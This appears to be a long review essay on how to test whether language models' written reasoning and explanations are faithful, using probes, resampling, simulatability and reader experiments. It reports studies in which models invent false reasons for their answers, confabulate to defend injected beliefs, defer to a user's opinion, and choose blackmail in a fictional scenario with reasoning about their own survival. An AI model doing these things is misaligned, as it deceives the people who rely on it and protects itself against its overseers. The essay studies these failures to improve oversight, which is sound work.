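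Boppana and colleagues also looked for moments where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe assigned at least 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer throughout. These responses had 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The researchers conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty and occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong, because the overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that roughly 15% of the moments came from responses where the probe stayed at or above 90%.

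Individual turns in the written reasoning also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the model reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turns tended to come before the shifts.

If much of the reasoning comes after the model is confident, it should be possible to stop it early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Elsewhere the researchers report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. These results show that the model could usually do without the later text, but not that the text had no effect when it was present.

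### Early answers can change

In one MMLU question, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. The difference between the versions came up at step 38 of the written reasoning, and both the model's answer and the probe's reading then changed. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer, and it would have been wrong to conclude from that early reading that the remaining reasoning didn't affect the answer.

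*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter standard for commitment. When asked directly, the model must give the correct answer at that point in the reasoning and at every later point tested. By this standard, models doing arithmetic usually committed to the correct answer only near the end of their reasoning, even though probes could detect relevant information much earlier.

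A probe may also detect which option the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this with logic puzzles in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option, a probe identified that option 96.6% of the time. A similar probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance.

This probably doesn't explain the MMLU results. Han and colleagues used a probe like that of Boppana and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. They could read the final answer much more easily than the next option, and could read it before any option letter had appeared. But they didn't run this test on DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, and even a strong reading of the final answer wouldn't show that the model could no longer change it.

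In other experiments, probes couldn't predict the answer early in the reasoning. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, Gemma-3 27B's reasoning averaged 260 tokens, and probes on single tokens stayed near chance until the last 40. Single-token probes also did badly on DeepSeek-R1, so this may reflect the probe more than the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through its reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than was possible from the input text, but by the end the probe was almost always right. So the result for the forecasting model, whose confidence was largely settled before it reasoned, doesn't hold for every model and task.

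Forced answers avoid the problem of training a probe, but they make the model answer at points where it would rarely do so on its own. A model that has just written "Option C would explain the symptoms" may pick C if forced to answer there, even if it was about to reject C in the next sentence. This may explain why, for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse at predicting the final answer in the second half of the reasoning. The models are unlikely to have become less settled as they approached their conclusions. Boppana and colleagues suggest that forced answers rely too heavily on whatever the model is working on at that moment.

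### Steps that only look unused

Suppose the clinic deletes "He is 71, and kidney disease is common at that age" and lets the model continue. The model still has the record, so it may write "At his age, the risk is considerable" two sentences later and recommend the test as before. The clinic might conclude that the deleted sentence had no effect, when the model had replaced it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that some kinds of sentence, such as those that carry out a calculation, are especially likely to come back this way.

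Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use resampling to test how much a model's answer depends on a sentence in its reasoning. They delete the sentence, have the model continue many times, and keep removing the same content until it stays out of the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail. When they removed each sentence only once, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. When they kept the content out, sentences that set out a plan mattered most. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take for the motive, were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

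They also compared the effects of inserting sentences the model might have written itself and sentences from elsewhere. Handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings, selected from the model's own possible continuations, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. So when a handwritten sentence has no effect, the reason may just be that the model was unlikely to write it at that point.

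*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores each reasoning step by its effect on the model's prediction. For Qwen3.6-35B, nearly 60% of the steps on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Some steps in which a model appeared to check its work also had little effect, which suggests that backtracking is not always genuine. But if two steps each suffice for the answer, they could both score near zero even though the model needed one of them.

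The most detailed study of individual steps is *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It applied the logit lens to nine models on seven sets of problems and counted a model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. It then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because it concerns the correct answer and not the model's own. A model that never considered the correct answer would score 100%, because both measures would be negative at every step.

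Li and colleagues' experiments on the text are more informative. At some steps the correct answer's probability jumped with no corresponding change in the text, which suggested hidden computation. They expected that cutting the reasoning at such a jump would lower accuracy. In 410 cases, accuracy was instead 4.6 percentage points higher than after a cut one or two steps away, and 16.1 points higher than after a cut at a random step. They conclude that the apparent hidden computation had no causal effect on average, and that the jumps often marked the point where the model's answer had settled.

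Their follow-up makes this less certain. In 73 cases they could compare cuts on both sides of the jump. Cutting just after the jump did 13.7 points better than nearby cuts, and cutting just before it did 2.7 points worse, which could easily be chance. They take this as further evidence that the text after the jump was redundant, and it probably was. But if keeping the step with the jump helps, that step may have contributed something.

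They also replaced single steps with text from the reasoning for other problems. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at steps where the model already seemed committed, which was indistinguishable from no effect, and by about 2 points at other steps. The difference supports their view that much of the text after commitment does not affect the answer, but 2 points is also a very small drop, which suggests that most single steps are replaceable. On one set of logic problems, replacing a step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points even where the model seemed committed.

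### Reasoning that drives the answer and misreports it

Even when the answer clearly depends on the reasoning, the model may give a false account of why it gave that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an item that the models almost always included, which was Einstein in this example. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with an inserted thought that it should leave that item out. In the "extreme" version, the reason was hatred of humans. In the "plausible" version, it might be that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

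| Model | Inserted thought | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, over 99% of the lists included the item, so the inserted thoughts changed the answers. When asked to explain their answers, the models often invented a reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

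Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every list, including those that did mention Einstein. If none of the replies about lists that mentioned him counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate among the lists that left him out would be about 63% for plausible thoughts, but still only 7% for extreme ones. The inserted thoughts were direct orders about what to write, which may be why they worked so well when Macar and colleagues' handwritten doubts did not. Because the thoughts were orders, the experiment shows little about how strongly models rely on ordinary reasons.

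The misreporting can also occur in the reasoning itself. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could often tell from a model's activations whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it wrote any reasoning. Steering the activations reversed 7 to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. In an example from *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a user asked for a haiku about a quark while researchers injected the concept "antibiotic" into the activations. The model falsely wrote that the user had corrected the request to antibiotics, and it produced a haiku about antibiotics.

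Reasoning can also bias an answer more subtly, without containing an obvious falsehood. Like Zaman and Srivastava, Macar and colleagues removed a professor's opinion from the prompt and gave a model back reasoning that had followed the opinion without mentioning it. On 40 questions, they supplied increasingly long portions of the reasoning. The more the model received, the more often it chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The opinion had slightly biased many small choices in the reasoning, such as which fact to recall, and had made the model write "Wait" 30% less often. In a similar experiment with job applications, the applicant's name affected which points the model raised about the same résumé, and those points affected whether it offered an interview.

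So the same reasoning can be faithful by one test and unfaithful by another. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that had failed the cue test and replaced it with three dots, counting it as faithful if the answer changed. Reasoning can fail the cue test because it omits the cue, yet pass this second test because the model used the reasoning. For the invented patient, the table shows the combinations of whether the model used the reasoning and whether the reasoning is true, assuming that his age is what matters.

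| | The reasoning gives his age | The reasoning gives only his blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the reasoning** | His age led it to write about age, and that text led to the test | His age made it look for risks, it wrote about blood pressure, and that text led to the test |
| **The model didn't use it** | His age had already settled the answer, and it then wrote about age | His age had already settled the answer, and it then wrote about blood pressure |

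The explanation in the lower left case is accurate, even though the model wrote it too late to affect the answer. The explanation in the upper right case would pass most of the tests in this section but still mislead the doctor.

Changing the reasoning helps tell the rows apart, and changing the record helps tell the columns apart. The clinic can combine the two when the reasoning mentions only blood pressure. In the original example, the model recommended the test in 90% of runs at age 71 and 20% at age 41. The clinic could take the reasoning written for the 71-year-old, cut it off before the recommendation, change the age in the record to 41, and have the model continue. If the rate stays near 90%, age affected the recommendation mainly through the text, even though the text never mentions age. If the rate falls to about 20%, the text made little difference. The clinic should repeat this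 with several pieces of reasoning, since any one of them may contain a sentence that the model would never have written about a 41-year-old.

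## Testing whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the model's explanation can predict its answers to other inputs. For example, a doctor might use an explanation to guess what the model will say about the next patient. If the model says it recommended a medical test because the patient is 71, the doctor will expect a different answer for a similar patient who is 41. Anyone who can send the model questions can measure simulatability, whereas most of the tests so far require tampering with the model's activations, reasoning or prompt.

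### Explanations that give the answer away

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed simulatability as a standard for explanations in 2017. Early tests of written explanations usually showed an observer a question and the model's explanation, then asked for the model's answer to that same question. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the explanation often reveals the answer. For example, anyone who reads "He needs a kidney test because of his age" can tell that the model recommended a kidney test. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another.

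To correct for this, they sorted the explanations by whether an observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, they calculated how much adding the explanation to the question improved the observer's accuracy, then averaged the two gains with equal weight. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and an observer who sees only the questions is right 70% of the time in both groups. The leaking explanations raise this to 100%, and the other ten lower it to 60%. Overall accuracy is now 96%, a gain of 26 points, but the adjusted score is the average of +30 and −10, or 10 points.

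Adjusting for leakage made a big difference. With explanations from one of their systems, the observer was right 93.7% of the time, yet the adjusted score was −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead. They also asked people to rate the explanations, and leakage predicted the ratings better than any of their other measures, apparently because people liked explanations that stated the answer.

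A cleaner solution is to ask the observer about a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) did this for explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but when asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

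Models wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. On yes-or-no questions, the tested models' answers matched the implied answers 77 to 84% of the time. That rate is hard to judge because the main results include no comparison with readers who hadn't seen the explanation. Explanations that the models wrote before answering did no better than ones they wrote afterwards.

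More importantly, accuracy in this sense had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.01 to 0.02, depending on the type of correlation). Each accuracy score came from only a few questions, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But two people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of nearly 0.4, so noise in the ratings can't fully explain the low correlation with accuracy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now very old, but the result is a reason to test an explanation's predictions rather than rely on readers' approval.

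The model can also choose the new question. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict, for example by changing a rejected applicant's degree from biology to computer science. They then gave the edited text to the model in a fresh conversation to check whether its verdict changed. Llama 2 70B did well on film reviews but not on the other tasks they tried. They note that a model could pass without any knowledge of itself if it both edited and judged reviews by what people consider favourable.

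### Looking for success instead of failure

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that researchers have spent too long looking for failures. Cue tests, for instance, can only score a model on cases where a cue changes its answer. If cues stop changing better models' answers, these tests will have no cases to score, whether or not the models' explanations have improved. Tests that look for mistakes in the reasoning have the same limitation, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

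The signal hasn't vanished yet, at least for models with public weights. The twelve models Young tested followed cues in more than 10,000 cases, and in a later experiment one set of cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to 35% of exam questions. Even so, a test that works only on a model's weaknesses is a poor choice for comparing models with different weaknesses.

Every useful model, however, gives different answers to different patients, so a test based on ordinary differences between patients won't run out of material.

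### Predictions about nearby cases

Mayne and colleagues took questions with two possible answers from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For the first six, they sorted numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and looked for pairs of records that differed in at most two features. They made sure the records near each original one included a mix of true outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease.

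They used existing records because editing a record can produce a person who couldn't exist. When they tried a method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. Not all of their records describe real people, though, because the employee data are synthetic and they generated the moral dilemmas themselves. For the dilemmas, they paired scenarios that had the same types of characters in different numbers. They used 1,000 pairs from each of the seven datasets.

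For each pair, the model under test answered the original question and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to the second question. They did this once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

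Suppose the clinic tries this on 100 pairs of patients. The predictors correctly predict the model's answer for 70 of the second patients without its explanations and for 79 with them. The gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so the explanations reduced errors by 30% on balance, perhaps by correcting twelve predictions and spoiling three. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 would mean they did not change accuracy, and a negative gain would mean they lowered it.

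All 18 models had positive gains, from 11 to 37%. The table shows five of these models, all from 2025. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
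| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

Very small models did badly, but among the rest, larger models had no clear advantage. The subject mattered more than size, with an average gain of 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30%. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that a model's average gain across subjects applies to kidney patients.

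Chance accounts for some of the missing gain, because nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain for two models by asking them each question repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most common answer would have achieved a gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

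### What the gain consists of

Without the explanation, predictors tended to expect the model's answer to change more often than it did. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this drop as a benefit of explanations, but it raises a question about the rest of the gain.

These false alarms fell by 17 percentage points, but the predictor's overall accuracy rose by only 11. So if the models' answers stayed the same in more than about 63% of pairs, the explanations made this predictor worse at spotting the changes that did occur. A share that high seems quite likely for patients who differ in only one or two respects. The doctor probably cares most about the changes, so the clinic should report accuracy separately for pairs where the answer changed and pairs where it didn't.

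The gain also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained about 11 or 12 percentage points from the explanations, and the two stronger ones, which made predictions for a smaller sample, gained about 5. The normalized gain, calculated from the reported accuracies, is also larger for the weaker predictors, at roughly a third compared with a little under a quarter for the stronger ones. So this measure may also lose its signal if better predictors can increasingly work out a model's criteria without explanations.

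### Would another model's explanation do as well?

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. The model's own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined the company, while Sonnet's emphasized her low salary and junior position given her age and education. A second employee had been there longer and had more education. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they had that model's own explanation,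 and were wrong when they had the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. I think there is good evidence that a model's own explanations help more than other models' explanations, but the difference is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, which is 88% as large. For the other families, the gain with other models' explanations was 91 to 95% as large. Any capable model that could see the question and the answer could therefore have provided most of the benefit.

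This weakens the case that a positive gain reflects self-knowledge, though the explanations could still be true, since models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria. Even the remaining advantage doesn't require a model to look inside itself. A model that tends to write about how long people have been in their jobs may do so both when it explains its first answer and when it answers about the second employee, and each time give the answer that its argument supports.

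### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors mispredict the model's second answer after reading the explanation. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases. The term is a little too strong, because the count seems to include cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation.

In one version of the trolley problem, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, explaining that the car shouldn't take active steps to hit someone. When the genders were swapped, both chose to swerve.

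A reader of either explanation would have confidently predicted the opposite. The models spared the women in both versions, so gender is the most obvious explanation. But each model answered each version only once, and some of these choices may be close to arbitrary. GPT-5.2's explanation in another dilemma was that its choice was arbitrary, and the method cannot give credit for that. Repeating each version a hundred times, as Matton and colleagues did with their nurse example, would show whether gender made the difference.

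Pairs that differ in two features also don't show which feature changed the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and explained this mainly by her job as a manager. It changed its prediction for an otherwise identical black woman who was divorced. The explanation hadn't mentioned race or marital status, so it was clearly incomplete, but the model could have used either or both. Across all the income questions, predictors were more likely to be misled when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. This suggests that the explanations usually failed by describing the relevant factors poorly, and only occasionally by concealing prejudice.

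### The reason a model names and the reason that fits its choices

Free-form explanations are hard to compare with anything. The models in Freedman and Toni's experiment instead named a single attribute, which often wasn't the decisive one under a rule fitted to the models' choices.

The rule gives each attribute a weight. If $d_f$ is how many levels better option A is than option B on attribute $f$, then

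$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{A}) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two drugs, with weights of 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.6 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is 0. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and durability and one level worse on safety. The total is 1.5 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.9, so the model should choose A about 71% of the time, and efficacy is the decisive attribute. If the model names durability instead, its explanation conflicts with the rule, and the two predict different answers when ratings are removed. Under the rule, removing the efficacy ratings lowers the total to −0.6, so the model should usually switch to B. Removing only the durability ratings lowers the total to 0.3, so the model should usually stay with A.

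Freedman and Toni ran this test on 314 choices where the attribute the model named differed from the one the rule inferred. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. Setting both options to "medium" on the attribute, instead of removing it, changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

When the model's stated reason and the rule disagreed, the rule was usually the better guide to what mattered. The stated reasons may be even worse than 36% suggests, since two responses to the same problem, sometimes with the options and attributes in a different order, disagreed 27% of the time anyway. But many of the disagreements were near ties, and it isn't a serious mistake to name safety when safety and efficacy mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the rule's top two attributes were closest,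 the model named a different top attribute from the rule 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

When one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

### Training models to be predictable

If prediction is a good test of an explanation, developers could also use it as a training target. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using cues like those described above, such as a professor's supposed opinion.

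1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Show another model, the simulator, the first question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts until the simulator gets it right.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't, then repeat.

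The basic reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Hase and Potts also weight examples differently depending on whether the reasoning helped or harmed a simulator that could otherwise see only the answer. The reward doesn't discourage the model from following the professor. The model only has to write reasoning that lets the simulator tell whether it did.

Plain accuracy would be a bad measure of success here. If cues change 16% of the answers, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 84% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, which combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches (recall) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags (the false positive rate):

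$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})}$$

The lazy simulator has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is 0. On a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, training raised recall from 12% to 87% with a false positive rate below 3%. At exactly 3%, the G-mean after training would be √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 0.92. (Before training it would be 0.34, and that is a bigger rise than the 31 to 48 points Hase and Potts report for their four main datasets, so the recall figures may not be averages over the same runs.)

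They report an overall improvement of about 35 points on cues. Asking a model for faithful reasoning, or making it reason for longer, helped much less. The improvement also carried over to cues that hadn't appeared in training.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the offence minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before training.

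The training may have taught the model to report its reasoning honestly, or it may have changed how the model reaches its answers. Perhaps the model used to drift towards the user's view while weighing up the donut, and now works out its own view first and then deliberately defers. Its explanation after training would be accurate in both cases, but only in the first would the model have become better at reporting what it was already doing. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction between shifting a model's descriptions to fit its behaviour and shifting its behaviour to fit its descriptions. We can't distinguish these changes by testing predictions, because both make the model easier to predict.

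The method helped far less with ordinary questions. When another model wrote varied questions related to the original, training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model answering more consistently, and a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. The doctor with a 71-year-old and a 41-year-old patient is asking this ordinary kind of question.

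Training also did little for cues *against* an answer, such as a hidden comment marking an option as incorrect. The G-mean rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts suspect that this is because language models handle negation badly. The poor result on cues against an answer is a serious gap for a clinic, where a referral letter may well include a note that a specialist has ruled out kidney disease.

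### Predictive rules can be false

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is easily mistaken for its converse, that an explanation which helps prediction must be faithful.

Nearly all the clinic's patients over 60 also take several medicines. Suppose the model's recommendation depends only on age, but its explanation is that it recommends the test for patients on several medicines. The clinic checks this explanation on 100 pairs of similar patients.

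| How the two patients differ | Pairs | Correct predictions from the true rule (age) | Correct predictions from the false rule (medicines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither age group nor medicines | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Age group only | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Medicines only | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If predictors get 70 right without an explanation, the true rule has a gain of 1.00 and the false one has a gain of 0.67, which is far higher than the average gain for any of the 18 real models. The false rule does so well because age and medicines are correlated in real records, which were used in order to preserve such correlations. The clinic can expose the false rule by adding patients who break the pattern, such as 41-year-olds on several medicines, even if some have to be invented. The same caution applies to belief explanations, including the single number from which Smolin and Wilder predicted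 a model's decisions.

### True descriptions can be useless

In the extreme case Chen and colleagues give, a complete list of a model's weights describes it perfectly, but no human reader could predict anything from it. Less extreme cases are common. "Attention in the middle layers carried the age forward" might be true of the invented patient's case, but it wouldn't help a predictor that doesn't know what the model then did with the age. A more capable predictor might already have guessed that age matters for kidney disease, so it wouldn't gain anything either. A gain of zero can therefore mean that the explanation is false, that the predictor couldn't use it, or that the predictor didn't need it. Trying predictors of different strengths, and looking at their accuracy as well as their gain, helps to distinguish these possibilities.

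A wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation was false. Suppose a model infers that eagles can fly from a general belief that birds can fly, but has also memorized that penguins can't. If it explains its answer about eagles by citing the general belief, the explanation is true, but a reader who relies on it will wrongly predict that the model will say penguins can fly. The explanation left out the exception for penguins, which played no part in the answer about eagles.

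How much this matters depends on what the clinic wants. If it only needs to know how many tests to order next month, the rule about medicines will work nearly as well as the true explanation. But the rule will stop working when the clinic starts to see a different mix of patients, such as young people who take several medicines after a transplant, and no one could have foreseen that from the old predictions.

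## Testing what an explanation does to its readers

A doctor who reads the model's explanation usually has to decide whether to order the test. To decide, the doctor needs to know whether the model is right about this patient, and being able to predict the model's next answer may not help with that. Learning how explanations affect such decisions requires experiments with people.

### Right answers and wrong answers

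Suppose some doctors at the clinic judge the model's recommendations without explanations and others judge the same ones with explanations. Let $R$ be the share of right recommendations they accept and $W$ the share of wrong ones. If a share $q$ of the recommendations is right, the doctors judge correctly this often:

$$\text{accuracy} = qR + (1-q)(1-W)$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.60 and $W$ is 0.50 without explanations, and that explanations raise both by 15 points. The doctors now accept more right and wrong recommendations alike, but the difference between $R$ and $W$, which measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, is still 0.10. If half the recommendations are right, the doctors' accuracy stays at 55%. If 90% are right, it rises from 59% to 71%, and someone who saw only that rise would think the explanations were informative. The clinic could probably have got much of this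 benefit by telling the doctors that the model is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore have to report $R$ and $W$ separately.

Researchers can separately test how well readers understand the model by asking them what it relied on or having them predict its answer for another patient. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from written narratives than from a list of numerical scores. The narratives did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's.

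### What ratings miss

Asking readers whether an explanation was clear or whether they trust the model is much easier, but their answers can be badly misleading. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam problems and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 56.5% of R1's own reasoning and for 83% of the arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards to defend R1's answers. DeepSeek V3 had seen only the problem and the answer, so it had no way of knowing how R1 got there.

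*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) similarly reports that readers gave R1's reasoning the lowest ratings for faithfulness and rated summaries of it higher, although a summary contains no extra information about what R1 did. Readers also found the full reasoning the most tiring to read, so their faithfulness ratings probably reflect ease of reading more than what the model did. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single response trusted it just as much when its explanation was unfaithful.

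*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared trust ratings with a test of whether readers noticed mistakes. Each of 800 people read one piece of AI reasoning about a moral question that came with a picture. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained an error the researchers had inserted.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
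| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Leaves out an important step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invents a detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust had a correlation of 0.82 with agreement with the verdict and −0.45 with reporting an error. Anyone who spots an error ought to trust the reasoning less, so careful readers would also produce the negative correlation that Park and colleagues take as a sign that people trust flawed reasoning. The omissions are better evidence for their worry, since about 60% of readers missed them and trust fell by only 0.37 points. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% without changing trust or agreement, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed that effect.

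The omissions are a problem for the clinic, because an influence left out of the model's reasoning is probably even harder to notice than a missing step in an argument.

### Setting up a fair test

Readers who can work out the answer themselves don't need the explanation. Palod and colleagues therefore recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. When shown only the model's answer, readers correctly judged whether it was right 80% of the time on problems where they said they knew the answer at once, and about 47% of the time on the others.

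Test questions can be too hard. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, started with 32 yes-or-no style questions and kept 12 that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Such questions are misleading as well as hard, since guessing would get half of them right. When answers came with no support, people in the experiment accepted 78% of the wrong ones and only 67% of the right ones.

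Experimenters usually make half the answers wrong. This gives them plenty of wrong answers to study and ensures that readers can't improve their accuracy just by accepting more answers, right and wrong alike. But readers who see errors this often may become warier than they would be with a more accurate model.

The test needs a group that sees only the answers, because people accept many answers even without an explanation. Paying people for correct judgments also helps, because it gives them a reason to read. Palod and colleagues paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. Kim and colleagues paid a flat fee, as did Marusich and colleagues.

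### Persuasive but not informative?

Palod and colleagues put 25 people in each of five groups. Everyone saw eight of R1's answers, four of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

The paper gives each group's accuracy and the share of right answers it accepted. With $q$ at one half, the formula above can be rearranged to give the share of wrong answers accepted:

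$$W = 1 + R - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

For the group that saw only the answers, this is 1 + 0.609 − 1.076, or about 0.53.

| Shown with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
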